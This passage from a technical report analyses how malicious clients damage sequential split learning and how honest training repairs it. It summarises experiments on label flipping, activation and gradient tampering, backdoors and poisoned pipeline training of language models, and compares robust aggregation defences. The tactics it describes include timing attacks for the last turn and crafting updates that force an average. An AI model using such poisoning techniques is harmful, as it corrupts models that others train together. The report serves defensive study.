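The next client inherits the network exactly as the malicious client leaves it. Write θ = (γ, φ) for the weights of both halves and θₘ for their values at the end of client m's turn. Let Tₘ stand for everything that happens in that turn, as a function that turns starting weights into final ones. The rule that Park and colleagues give for sequential training is then

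θₘ₊₁ = Tₘ₊₁(θₘ)

The basic protocol never mixes θₘ with older weights or with another client's version, so nothing dilutes the malicious turn.

*How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of such a chain. Each step outputs one of two fixed sets of weights, regardless of its starting point, so the result jumps between the two forever and depends only on the latest step. A client that hands over weights of its own choosing likewise replaces γ regardless of its previous value, but does not do this to φ.

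### Correct gradients at the wrong point

An honest successor computes the true gradient on real data with the right labels, but it does so at the weights it received. Suppose these differ by an offset d from the weights θ that an honest predecessor would have left. For a small offset,

∇L(θ + d) ≈ ∇L(θ) + Hd

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Li and Lyu, 2024) uses this expansion to analyse honest clients that pass a whole model from one to the next, and its theory also covers sequential split learning. In that analysis, the offset comes from earlier clients' updates, and Hd is an error to keep small.

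After an attack, a gradient step subtracts the same term, ηHd, from the offset d, leaving d − ηHd. This repairs the damage in directions where the loss curves upwards, because the offset shrinks there. The offset stays the same where the loss is flat and grows where the loss curves downwards.

In the two-weight network f(x) = φγx, honest training after an attack can restore the predictions without restoring the weights. The earlier 79-step attack with false activations left γ at 0.8, φ at about −1.24 and the honest output at −0.99. An honest client that trains next, with the same learning rate of 0.1, needs 15 steps to bring the output back above 0.64, its value before the attack. The loss then falls almost to zero, but the weights settle near γ = −0.83 and φ = −1.20, whereas uninterrupted honest training would have brought both to 1. The server's weight φ keeps the negative sign it learned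 from the false activations, and the client's weight γ becomes negative to match.

### A simple model of damage and repair

The following model is this report's own illustration. It assumes that one set of weights is optimal for all M clients' data. Each client's turn multiplies the network's distance from those weights by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. Once per round, the malicious client's turn also adds an offset δ, always in the same direction.

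Let A be the distance just after the malicious turn. The M − 1 honest turns that follow reduce it to ρ^(M−1)A. The next malicious turn multiplies that by ρ and adds δ, which gives ρ^M A + δ. Once the pattern has settled, this must equal A again, so

A = δ/(1 − ρ^M)

With ten clients and ρ = 0.8, the distance peaks at 1.12δ and falls to 0.15δ just before the next attack. The peak settles quickly, since an attack starting from the optimum takes the distance to δ and the second attack takes it to 1.11δ. The table shows how these distances depend on ρ for ten clients. The last column averages the distances at the ends of the ten turns, and equals δ/(M(1 − ρ)).

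| ρ | Just after the malicious turn | Just before the next one | Average over the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00δ | 0.002δ | 0.20δ |
| 0.8 | 1.12δ | 0.15δ | 0.50δ |
| 0.95 | 2.49δ | 1.57δ | 2.00δ |
| 0.99 | 10.46δ | 9.55δ | 10.00δ |

The network swings between damaged and nearly clean when honest turns repair a lot, whereas little repair makes the swings proportionally smaller but lets damage accumulate over many rounds. Near an optimum, the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so at ρ = 0.8 the loss is about 55 times as high at the peak as at the trough. Accuracy can therefore swing within each round, and Park and colleagues observed large fluctuations in undefended training. Adding honest clients lowers the average distance, but the peak never falls below δ, however many are added.

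The value of ρ depends on the number of steps in a turn and on the curvature of the loss. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, a turn of E steps at learning rate η gives ρ = (1 − ηλ)^E. In Park and colleagues' MNIST settings (79 steps per turn and a learning rate of 0.001), ρ = 0.8 corresponds to a curvature of about 2.8.

In a direction with a tenth of that curvature, ρ is 0.98 and the offset builds up to about 5δ. Each unit of distance adds less loss there, but the offset grows enough that the peak excess loss is about twice as high as in the steeper direction. A client that knew the flatter directions could target them when it substitutes weights in γ. Tampering with gradients would shift the weights less easily in those directions, because the gradients there are small.

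### Position in the queue

If the order is fixed and training stops at the end of a round, the malicious client's position determines how much damage remains. With ten clients and ρ = 0.8, the final distance is 1.12δ if it trains last, 0.57δ if it trains seventh, 0.29δ if it trains fourth and 0.15δ if it trains first. The model is at its worst just after the malicious client's turn, so if that client trains last, all the clients go on to use the model in that state. With a new random order each round, the expected final distance is 0.5δ, but there is still a one-in-ten chance that the malicious client trains last in the final round.

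The order of training also matters when every client is honest. *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* reports an experiment with chest X-rays from five sources, in which each client trained first in one run and last in another. The model scored on average 31 per cent lower on a client's own data when that client trained first. For one hospital, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73 when it trained last and 0.16 when it trained first. For another, the relative drop in kappa grew from 20 per cent with two clients to 63 per cent with five. The clients never passed their layers to one another, so later clients overwrote earlier learning only through the server's half of the model.

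### Clients with different data

The X-ray results are hard to reconcile with a model in which every honest client's turn moves the network towards the same optimum. Such an optimum may well exist, since Dherin and colleagues point out that a network with more weights than it needs can generally fit every batch perfectly at once. It is harder to tell whether training on one client's data brings the network closer to that optimum.

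*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear regression, a client's turn never moves the weights further from a set of weights that fits every client's data, if such a set exists. Each turn in this setting trains to convergence on one client's data, which moves the weights to the nearest point that fits those data.

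The repair factor ρ depends on how the clients' data relate. In a model with two weights and two clients holding one example each, the weights that fit each client's example form a line. Each projection from one line to the other multiplies the distance to their crossing point by the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 37 degrees gives ρ = 0.8. If the lines are nearly parallel, the distance hardly shrinks, but a point close to both lines already has a low loss. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that, with T clients in a repeating order, the average loss on data already seen is at most T²/√k after k turns, in suitably scaled units, even when the distance shrinks arbitrarily slowly.

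If a client's data do not constrain the weights in some direction, its training leaves any offset in that direction unchanged. For example, if only one honest client holds images of the digit 7, the others may do little to repair damage that is specific to 7s. A backdoor can be even harder to remove, because honest clients may have no inputs that contain the trigger. It may still fade, because in a real network the trigger shares weights with the features that honest clients train, but ordinary training doesn't directly correct it.

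If the clients' optima differ, each turn also pulls the network away from what the other clients need. If every turn moves the weights 20 per cent of the way towards that client's optimum, ρ is again 0.8. With ten clients, the network at the end of a round then settles at a weighted average of the ten optima, in which the last client counts for 22 per cent and the first for 3 per cent. A malicious client that trains towards a false optimum likewise has more influence on this average the later its turn comes in the round.

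In *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) measured such overwriting in a form of SplitFed that averages the client halves but trains the server half on one client after another. Each of ten clients held mostly one CIFAR-10 class. The model was consistently most accurate on the classes of the clients that the server processed last. Its overall accuracy reached only 43 per cent after 100 rounds, against 80 per cent when every client had a similar mix of classes. All the clients were honest, so a later turn that erases a malicious client's work may also erase an honest client's.

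Methods meant to prevent forgetting could also slow repair. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes SLwF, a method that revisits earlier knowledge and uses a running average to slow updates. Slower updates would probably reduce the damage a malicious client does in its turn, but would also reduce how much the honest clients after it repair.

### One large push

The repair model also assumes that honest training brings different starting points closer together. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) gives conditions for this by comparing two runs that take the same gradient step from different weights, as an attacked run and a clean one would. With a small enough learning rate η, the gap between the weights shrinks if the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and does not grow if the loss is merely convex. For non-convex losses,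 such as those of neural networks, a step can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηβ, where β limits how fast the gradient changes. If ηβ is 0.01, this worst-case bound lets the gap more than double over 79 honest steps, though real runs may do much better.

The two-weight network can get stuck after the substitution described earlier, in which the client handed over γ = −1 when φ was 1. Honest steps then shrink both weights towards zero at the same rate. The loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and stays there however many honest turns follow, because both gradients are zero when both weights are zero.

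Such an exact balance is unlikely in practice. If the client hands over −0.99 instead, honest training escapes, but the output is still below 0.1 after 40 steps and passes 0.64 only at step 55. If the next client had a 79-step turn, it would spend most of that turn undoing a single substitution.

An experiment on a different attack suggests that a brief attack can also set back training in larger networks. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker changed only the order in which genuine data reached the model. One badly ordered pass through the data could slow learning or even erase all earlier progress. That attacker controlled the entire pass, whereas one client in split learning controls a single turn in each round.

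A malicious client can remove earlier progress by replacing the weights. *Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) tested this with a whole model passed round a ring of 100 participants, 33 of them malicious. Undefended training suffered badly when the malicious participants replaced the weights with random numbers. Honest participants had little chance to repair the damage, because each made only one update per turn and there were on average about two honest turns for every malicious one. Flipping the sign of every weight was a weak attack, perhaps because each malicious participant partly undid the previous one's flip. Flipping the signs in randomly chosen layers was a stronger attack. In ordinary split learning, a single malicious client could replace only γ, and later clients would have far more updates in which to recover.

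### Momentum and occasional attacks

Park and colleagues use plain gradient descent, in which a false gradient affects the weights only in the step that uses it. Many optimisers also use past gradients. With momentum, the server updates a running sum v ← 0.9v + g, where g is the current gradient, and then moves φ by −ηv. If the server keeps v between turns, the malicious client's gradients still contribute to updates of φ after its turn has ended.

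The damage passed to the next client is easiest to see when a malicious client sends a single false gradient in the last step of its turn. Only a tenth of the movement this gradient causes happens in that step, and the rest happens while the next client is training. Most of the movement is over within about 20 steps, but it makes an honest client's turn look worse than it was.

Past gradients affect Adam's updates for longer. Adam divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, which at its usual setting keeps 99.9 per cent of its previous squared value at each step. Suppose the server's gradients are ten times their normal size throughout a 79-step malicious turn. Honest updates to φ then start at about a third of their normal size. In a round with 12 clients, they are still only about half their normal size when the malicious client's next turn arrives. Repair is slower throughout,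 as if ρ had risen. The client's half of the model avoids this effect if clients hand over only γ and each starts with a fresh optimiser.

A malicious client can also choose when to attack. With ten clients and ρ = 0.8, attacking every fifth round instead of every round cuts the average distance from 0.5δ to 0.1δ, but the peak only from 1.12δ to 1.00δ. A client that has behaved well until then can spoil the final model by attacking once, in the last turn of the last round. Rieger and colleagues warn that attackers may alternate between good and bad behaviour to avoid exclusion.

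### The cost of late discovery

Suppose the third of 12 clients is malicious, and the server finds out at the end of the round. By then, the nine honest clients that follow have made 711 updates to each half of the network, at 79 per turn. The server cannot simply subtract the malicious client's contribution, because every later gradient depended on weights that contained it. In the simple model, the remaining damage is ρ⁹δ. In a real network, calculating it would require tracing how each honest update changed the offset, but the server lacks the clients' data and, in many systems, their half of the weights.

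The server also can't identify the good updates and replay them from a clean start. Rieger and colleagues point out that two clients with identical data may produce different updates if they begin from different weights. An update from a damaged starting point may include repairs that a clean network doesn't need. To be sure of removing the malicious client's influence, the server has to return to the weights from before that client's turn and ask the honest clients to train again. If the same client attacks in every round and the server discovers it only after ten, the server has to discard 108 honest turns.

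Continuing to train may take less computation than discarding the later models and repeating the training, when the only harm is lower accuracy and honest turns repair it well. At ρ = 0.8, ten honest turns remove 89 per cent of an offset. But continuing is a poor choice against a backdoor, because training on honest data may not remove it. Rieger and colleagues give backdoors as their reason for discarding the later models. They add that the server must keep checking for attacks during the repeated training, since a client that behaved well the first time may attack the second time.

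Restoring an earlier model also requires both halves from the same point in training. The server can store old copies of φ, but each works properly only with the γ that trained alongside it, which may exist only on a client's device. In *ZORRO* (2025), a defence for split learning, clients pass on a list of recent checkpoints so that the next client can start from an earlier one.

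## How much damage experiments have measured

Park and colleagues attacked ordinary sequential split learning without a defence, and some of their runs had only one malicious client. Other experiments involve more attackers, a malicious server or a different way of dividing the network, so their figures apply less directly to this case.

### Image classifiers under three attacks

Park and colleagues trained one classifier on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10.

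| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 12 | 20 |
| Training images per client | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Updates per turn | 79 | 40 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Client half | Two convolutional layers, then 32 units | Three convolutional layers, then 256 units |
| Server half | 10 units | 128, 64 and 10 units |
| Malicious clients in the main comparison | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious clients in further runs | 1, 3 or 5 | 1, 4 or 9 |

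On every mini-batch, each malicious client used one of the three attacks described earlier: it shifted the labels by three, sent activations that were nine-tenths noise, or reversed the cut-layer gradient.

With three malicious clients on MNIST, label flipping and gradient tampering made test accuracy swing widely from round to round. Activation tampering did much less damage, and the classifier still learned quickly, although it ended up less accurate than one trained with a defence. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients, activation tampering stopped the undefended classifier from learning at all.

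The direction of the false activations does not explain this contrast. With 32 units at the cut layer, the tampered vector points against the honest one in about a quarter of cases. With 256 units, the share falls to about 4 per cent, because a random vector is usually closer to perpendicular to the honest one. If direction determined the damage, the attack should have been milder on CIFAR-10.

A more likely explanation is that the CIFAR-10 network was harder to train. Noise makes the server half's output depend less on the activations. When the output barely depends on them, the gradient returned at the cut layer is close to zero, so the client half hardly learns either, even during honest turns. Honest clients had three server layers to retrain on CIFAR-10, compared with one on MNIST, and they had harder images, half as many updates per turn and a learning rate one-fifth as high. Four malicious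 clients may have been enough to keep that network from ever starting to learn. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

### The runs with one malicious client

A single malicious client made 79 of the 948 updates (8 per cent) in each MNIST round and 40 of the 800 (5 per cent) in each CIFAR-10 round. In the main comparisons, malicious clients made 25 per cent of the updates on MNIST and 20 per cent on CIFAR-10. The complete failure on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how much damage one client can do.

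Park and colleagues plot the accuracy of the runs with one malicious client but do not state the values. They report that training became slower and less accurate as the number of malicious clients rose. Across these runs, undefended training was generally slower and less accurate than defended training. One malicious client therefore probably did some harm, but less than three or four did.

The earlier repair model gives a rough comparison between one and three malicious clients. Suppose there are 12 clients, each turn keeps 80 per cent of the network's distance from the best weights, and each malicious turn adds an offset δ in the same direction. With three evenly spaced malicious clients, the distance swings between 1.69δ just after an attack and 0.87δ just before the next. With one, it swings between 1.07δ and 0.09δ. A single attacker's peak damage is nearly two-thirds that of three attackers,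 but honest clients undo most of it before the next attack.

The published curves would not show such a pattern clearly. They give one accuracy value per round, so the damage each value captures could depend on when the malicious client trains within the round. The single-client curves are also moving averages, over 10 rounds for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, which smooth out brief drops.

The plots include no run without an attack, so they show the benefit of a defence more clearly than the total damage. Honest clients could also repair the model more easily because all the clients' data came from the same distribution. If the clients were hospitals with different patients, an honest client's turn might undo less of the damage.

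Park and colleagues leave out federated averaging because its "attack models" are incompatible with theirs. A client in federated averaging trains the whole network, so it has no cut-layer activations to falsify and receives no cut-layer gradient. Label flipping would still work, since a client can train on wrong labels under either method, so they could have compared the two under that attack. Without that comparison, the experiments cannot show whether a malicious client does more damage in sequential training than in parallel training.

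### Backdoors in the U-shaped version

Rieger and colleagues give exact figures, but they tested backdoors in U-shaped split learning, usually with two malicious clients out of ten. They measured how often the model gave inputs with the trigger the attacker's chosen label, and how accurate it remained on clean inputs. The default trigger on CIFAR-10 was a striped background behind a car. On the other datasets, it was a rectangle added to the image, and they also tried the rectangle on CIFAR-10.

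| Dataset | Trigger | Backdoor success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Striped background | 59.3 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rectangle | 100.0 | 66.6 |
| MNIST | Rectangle | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Rectangle | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photographs) | Rectangle | 93.3 | 76.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Rectangle | 30.0 | 58.0 |

Some of these successes are ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a model with no backdoor assigned the target label to 10.5 per cent of the images with a rectangle, partly because the rectangle covered some of the object. The traffic-sign model misclassified 42 per cent of clean images, so ordinary mistakes may also account for part of the attack's 30 per cent success rate there.

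The attacks usually had little effect on clean accuracy. Rieger and colleagues tested the striped-background backdoor on four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each with an attack-free run.

| Network | Clean accuracy without attack (%) | Clean accuracy with attack (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 66.6 | 59.3 |
| Small convolutional network | 64.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
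| GoogLeNet | 63.5 | 57.9 | 16.7 |
| VGG11 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 76.7 |

VGG11 was 2.1 points more accurate with the attack than without it, so differences of a few points may be due to variation between runs. A server that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss a backdoor that worked most of the time.

The backdoor became less effective when the malicious clients poisoned more than half of their training images. It worked 85.3 per cent of the time when they poisoned a quarter of the images, 88.7 per cent at one half, 59.3 per cent at three-quarters (the setting behind the figures above) and 24.0 per cent when they poisoned all of them. Poisoning every image also reduced clean accuracy to 51.0 per cent, about 18 points below the attack-free run. Rieger and colleagues suggest that training on a single target label makes the model overfit in a way that honest clients can easily reverse.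 This fits the weak backdoor better than the low clean accuracy, which honest training had evidently not restored.

Another experiment gives some evidence that how well honest clients repair the model depends on the data they hold. Rieger and colleagues had malicious clients try to make the model swap two CIFAR-10 classes, and repeated this for every pair. On average, the model gave the swapped labels to 22.7 per cent of the affected images, compared with 3.4 per cent for a model that had not been attacked. They attribute the modest result to honest clients, who held correctly labelled images of both classes and trained against the swap. The backdoor that used cars in front of striped backgrounds worked 59.3 per cent of the time, and few honest clients had such pictures. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

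Differences between clients' data had a smaller effect on the striped-background backdoor. It worked 60.7 per cent of the time when every client drew images evenly from all classes, and 44.7 per cent of the time when each client drew 40 per cent of its images from one main class. Clean accuracy also fell, from 69.4 to 59.5 per cent.

Rieger and colleagues also found the backdoor less effective when the share of malicious clients was low, but they plot this result without stating values. In other runs, they varied the number of clients from five to 20 and kept a fifth of them malicious. The smallest system therefore had one malicious client, which took one turn in five, the same share as two malicious clients out of ten. With one malicious client out of ten, nine honest turns would separate attacks, compared with an average of four when a fifth of the clients are malicious.

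These attackers also controlled the loss, which they could not do in ordinary split learning. Rieger and colleagues tested an attack that maximised the loss, but they report its result only with their defence on. Their results without the defence therefore measure how well a hidden behaviour can survive sequential training, but not how far a U-shaped client could lower general accuracy if it tried.

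### When the server is the attacker

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, found that split learning was hard to poison in most of their experiments. But their attacker was the server, and all the clients were honest.

They tried two attacks on ordinary split learning with one, three, five or seven clients. In both, the server tried to plant a backdoor through the gradients it returned to honest clients. In the first attack, the server trained its own copy of the client half on a dataset in which half the images carried a trigger. It combined the loss on this dataset with the loss on an honest client's images and backpropagated the combined loss. In the second, the server passed half the incoming activations through an autoencoder, a network trained here to turn clean activations into ones that a backdoored client half would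 produce.

The trigger was large, a square of 8 by 8 pixels in images 28 or 32 pixels wide. Even so, the second attack's success rate was almost always near zero. The first attack reached 100 per cent at best on MNIST and just under 79 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but most settings gave far lower rates. When Tajalli and colleagues shrank the trigger to 4 by 4 pixels in early tests, the best result on MNIST was 30 per cent.

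A layer's gradient is the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input, which helps explain why the malicious server struggled. The server can falsify the error signal, but the input comes from the honest client's clean data. Tajalli and colleagues show that, to produce the update a poisoned image would cause, the server would have to rescale the gradient at every client layer by a ratio involving activations it cannot see. A malicious client doesn't have this problem, because it chooses its own inputs and also sends the activations used to compute the server's gradient.

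They think the attack worked on MNIST mainly because the images are simple. A large trigger can remain recognisable after passing through a few convolutional layers, even if those layers never learned it. The server half, which the attacker controls, can then respond to it. Giving clients more layers usually weakened the attack. Wan and colleagues studied malicious clients in SplitFed and found that more client layers strengthened the attacks. In both cases, the attack was stronger when the attacker controlled more of the network.

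Tajalli and colleagues think a malicious client could feasibly plant a backdoor, but they expect the main obstacle to be a "cancellation effect", in which training the clients in turn counteracts it. They did not measure this effect with a malicious client, but a related test suggests that clean training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. They took an MNIST model whose backdoor worked every time, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on clean digits. The backdoor still worked 57.4 per cent of the time. Honest clients in split learning would update every layer, which might weaken the backdoor further.

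### False activations and gradients between many machines

Machines also exchange activations and gradients in the pipeline-parallel training of large language models, where each machine runs a group of successive layers, called a stage. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) examined the risk of training on untrusted machines. The attacker takes over a stage at random and sends false activations forwards or false gradients backwards.

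Lu and colleagues argue that such an attack can seriously impede training and is hard for the next machine to recognise. A federated learning server can compare updates from many copies of the same model, but a single pipeline has only one copy of each stage. If one stage sends a vector of zeros, the next has no equivalent output to compare it with, so it processes the zeros and passes the result on. A split-learning server has a similar problem when clients train one at a time.

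Dolatabadi and colleagues measured the damage in the 0.6-billion-weight language model mentioned earlier. They used 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. Training ran for 5,000 steps, and the attacks began after the first 1,000. The table compares the final validation loss (lower is better) when malicious workers changed the activations with the loss when they changed the gradients in the same way. Neither case had a defence.

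| False values | Activations changed | Gradients changed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.821 | 3.821 |
| All zeros | 11.761 | 3.942 |
| All ones | 7.778 | 10.630 |
| Random values | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 10.157 |
| True values plus random noise | 3.892 | 10.813 |
| Noise matched to the true mean and spread | 7.682 | 4.176 |
| Every sign reversed | 4.109 | 3.893 |
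| Signs flipped at random, 1 per cent of entries | 4.670 | 3.982 |

The loss of 11.761 means that, with zeroed activations, the network predicted no better than a uniform guess. Llama 3, the family of models used here, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The losses near 7.7 probably reflect a less complete failure, in which the model has learned which tokens are common but makes little use of the preceding text.

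Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the differences between activation and gradient attacks to two causes. Activations are much larger than gradients, and false activations disturb more of the network. The wider disturbance helps explain the results for zeros. When a worker sends a zero gradient, the earlier layers lose that worker's contribution but can still learn from the other copies, whereas zero activations remove information that all later layers need. The difference in size helps explain the results for matched noise, which is large when it imitates activations and small when it imitates gradients.

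Despite these two reasons, gradients are sometimes the more dangerous target. Ones, random values, old values and added noise all did more harm as gradients than as activations. For ones and random values, the size of the false gradient probably outweighs its shorter reach. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude only that activation attacks are as threatening as gradient attacks.

The results for zeros may also exaggerate the lasting damage. A Llama-style network has no added constants in its main layers, so zeros at one stage lead to zeros at every later stage and equal probabilities at the output, whatever the weights are. If malicious workers were still sending zeros during validation, the loss would be 11.76 even if the weights were undamaged. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured a loss of 11.761 on all three text collections they used, which fits this explanation. False gradients cannot directly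 affect a validation pass, so the gradient results measure only damage to the weights.

Reversing the sign of every activation did less harm than flipping 1 per cent of signs at random, which suggests that the damage depends on how consistent the change is as well as how large it is. Later layers may be able to adapt to a consistent reversal, much as the two-weight network's server half adapted to an activation of −0.8, but random flips give them no fixed pattern to learn.

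This experiment is not directly comparable to one malicious client in split learning. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and averaging with honest copies diluted their updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues also activated only a quarter of the malicious workers at the same time. In sequential split learning, the malicious client's updates are undiluted during its turn, but the honest clients then train without interference.

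The attackers also controlled different parts of the network than a malicious split-learning client would. Dolatabadi and colleagues assigned the first layer and the last two to honest participants, because an attacker who controlled them could corrupt the inputs or labels directly. In split learning, a malicious client always runs the first layers, and in the U-shaped version it runs the last layers too. The experiment therefore excluded some of the easiest attacks for a split-learning client.

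### What the studies show about one client

| Study | Attacker | Evidence about a single malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 of 12 clients on MNIST; 1, 4 or 9 of 20 on CIFAR-10 | Direct evidence, but only as smoothed curves. One client appears to do less harm than several. |
| Rieger and colleagues | Usually 2 of 10 clients, in the U-shaped version | Backdoors can survive honest turns. A smaller share of malicious clients makes them less effective, but the paper states no figure for one client in ten. |
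| Tajalli and colleagues | The server, with honest clients | No direct evidence. The difficulty of poisoning clients from the server does not apply to a malicious client. |
| Lu and colleagues | A randomly chosen stage of a pipeline | Indirect evidence. False values from one machine can spread when the next has nothing to compare them with. |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | A quarter of the workers at each stage, not all active at once | Indirect evidence. False activations and false gradients can each ruin training, but the attackers work alongside honest copies and do not take turns. |

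## Why averaging in federated learning behaves differently

Sequential training and federated averaging combine the clients' work differently. Let θ be the weights of the whole network at the start of a round and Tₘ, as before, everything that happens in client m's turn. If all M clients hold equal amounts of data, one round of each method is:

sequential: θ ← T_M(… T₂(T₁(θ)) …)

parallel: θ ← (1/M) · [T₁(θ) + T₂(θ) + … + T_M(θ)]

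In the parallel formula, every client receives the same θ, and the server averages a malicious client's result with the others before any client trains on it.

Suppose the malicious client's weights differ by δ from those honest training would have produced. In the chain, the next client starts with the full offset δ, while averaging over M clients reduces it to δ/M, or a tenth of δ with ten clients. Averaging therefore protects the model against a single malicious client only if something limits the size of δ.

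### One client can fix the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no weighted sum of updates can withstand even one participant that may send any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the clients' updates V₁ to Vₙ, with no weight λ equal to zero, and the last client wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

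Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

When the server multiplies the malicious client's update by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest updates cancel and only U remains. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which client was malicious.

In the two-weight network f(x) = φγx, this can stop training permanently. Ten federated clients each hold a copy of the whole network, with both weights at 0.8, and take one step. Nine honest clients each report a change of +0.0288 in both weights. To make the average change −0.8, the malicious tenth client reports 10 × (−0.8) − 9 × 0.0288 = −8.2592 for each weight. Both weights become exactly zero, where both gradients are also zero, so honest training cannot change them again.

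The proof assumes that the malicious client knows what the others will send, but a rough guess works nearly as well. If the client ignores the honest updates and reports −8, both weights end at about 0.026. Honest training can escape from there, though slowly at first.

Averaging may be more dangerous than split learning when a client can send anything, because a federated client can overwrite the whole network, while a client in ordinary split learning can overwrite only γ. If a split learning client passed on γ = 0 while φ was 0.8, the next honest client's step would raise γ to 0.08 and training would recover.

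The federated attack is easier to spot, however, because the false update is about 287 times as large as an honest one. If the server capped every update at the length of an honest one, the attack could shift the average only by a limited amount. The average change would be 0.023 instead of 0.0288, so training would slow by a fifth. A cap would not prevent substitution in the chain, because nothing dilutes the weights a malicious client hands over, so they can be of ordinary size.

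A client can plant a backdoor without sending oversized updates. *USPLIT-VQA* (2026) tested a U-shaped system that answers questions about images and combines the clients' contributions. One malicious client flipped 30 per cent of its labels and put a white square on 20 per cent of its samples. When all clients had equal weight, the backdoor worked 44.1 per cent of the time. Weighting clients by an estimate of their contribution cut this to 0.6 per cent and raised accuracy from 61.2 to 65.2 per cent. With two or more malicious clients, the backdoor often succeeded under every scheme tested.

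### The same average damage, with a lower peak

The earlier model of damage and repair helps explain how a diluted attack can still add up. Let D be the distance from the best weights at the start of a parallel round. Each honest client reduces it to ρD, and the malicious client ends at ρD + δ. The average is ρD + δ/M, so once the distance has settled,

D = δ/(M(1 − ρ))

With ten clients and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.5δ. If honest training hardly corrects the damage, as may happen with a backdoor, ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, the result is 10δ, even after the division by ten.

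This equals the sequential chain's average over a round, given earlier, so in this model sequential training is worse at its peak but not on average.

After a single attack, the damage starts larger in the chain but fades faster than it does with averaging. In the chain, the offset starts at δ, and ten honest turns reduce it to 0.11δ within one round. With averaging, it starts at 0.1δ, but each round removes only a fifth of what is left, so the same proportional reduction takes ten rounds.

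The equality depends on honest clients all moving towards the same optimum and repairing the same fraction ρ in both schemes, which requires the same learning rate and number of steps. It also depends on the server weighting clients equally, on offsets shrinking and adding up without interacting, and on the malicious client producing the same δ in both schemes. The last assumption is doubtful, because a client can alter every weight directly only in federated learning.

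The chain also has a higher average loss than parallel training, even though their average distances are equal, because loss grows with the square of the distance, so the peaks raise the average more than the troughs lower it. With ten clients and ρ = 0.8, the chain's excess loss is 38 per cent higher on average.

Some systems combine averaging with sequential training. *On the Convergence of Federated Averaging with Cyclic Client Participation* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which groups of clients take turns, for example because phones in different time zones charge at different hours. The server averages within a group and passes the result to the next. The table applies the same model to ten clients, one of them malicious, with every member of a group taking part.

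| Clients per group | Distance just after the attack | Distance just before the next | Average distance | Average excess loss (full averaging = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential) | 1.12δ | 0.15δ | 0.5δ | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.74δ | 0.30δ | 0.5δ | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.56δ | 0.44δ | 0.5δ | 1.01 |
| 10 (parallel) | 0.50δ | 0.50δ | 0.5δ | 1.00 |

Averaging even two clients' updates at a time removes most of the extra loss, but it doesn't remove the attack. With only two updates, the server can't use a majority to tell which one is false.

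### Comparing updates from a common start

Parallel training also lets the server compare updates before it uses them, which is a larger advantage than dilution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server sends the same weights to every client, receives one vector from each, and combines the vectors with a rule of its choice. Honest clients all estimate a useful change to the same weights, so their vectors should broadly agree if their data are similar. Robust aggregation uses that agreement to limit the influence of outliers.

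*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines two common rules that treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle of the values the clients propose for a weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients to tolerate. It then uses the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so tolerating one malicious client takes at least five clients.

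Suppose four honest clients propose changes of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15 to one weight, and a fifth proposes −10.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest values | 0.110 |
| Average of all five | −1.912 |
| Median | 0.100 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.097 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | 0.100 |

Whatever number the fifth client sends, the median stays between 0.10 and 0.11, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.097 and 0.12. Krum can select a malicious update, but only if it is close to honest ones.

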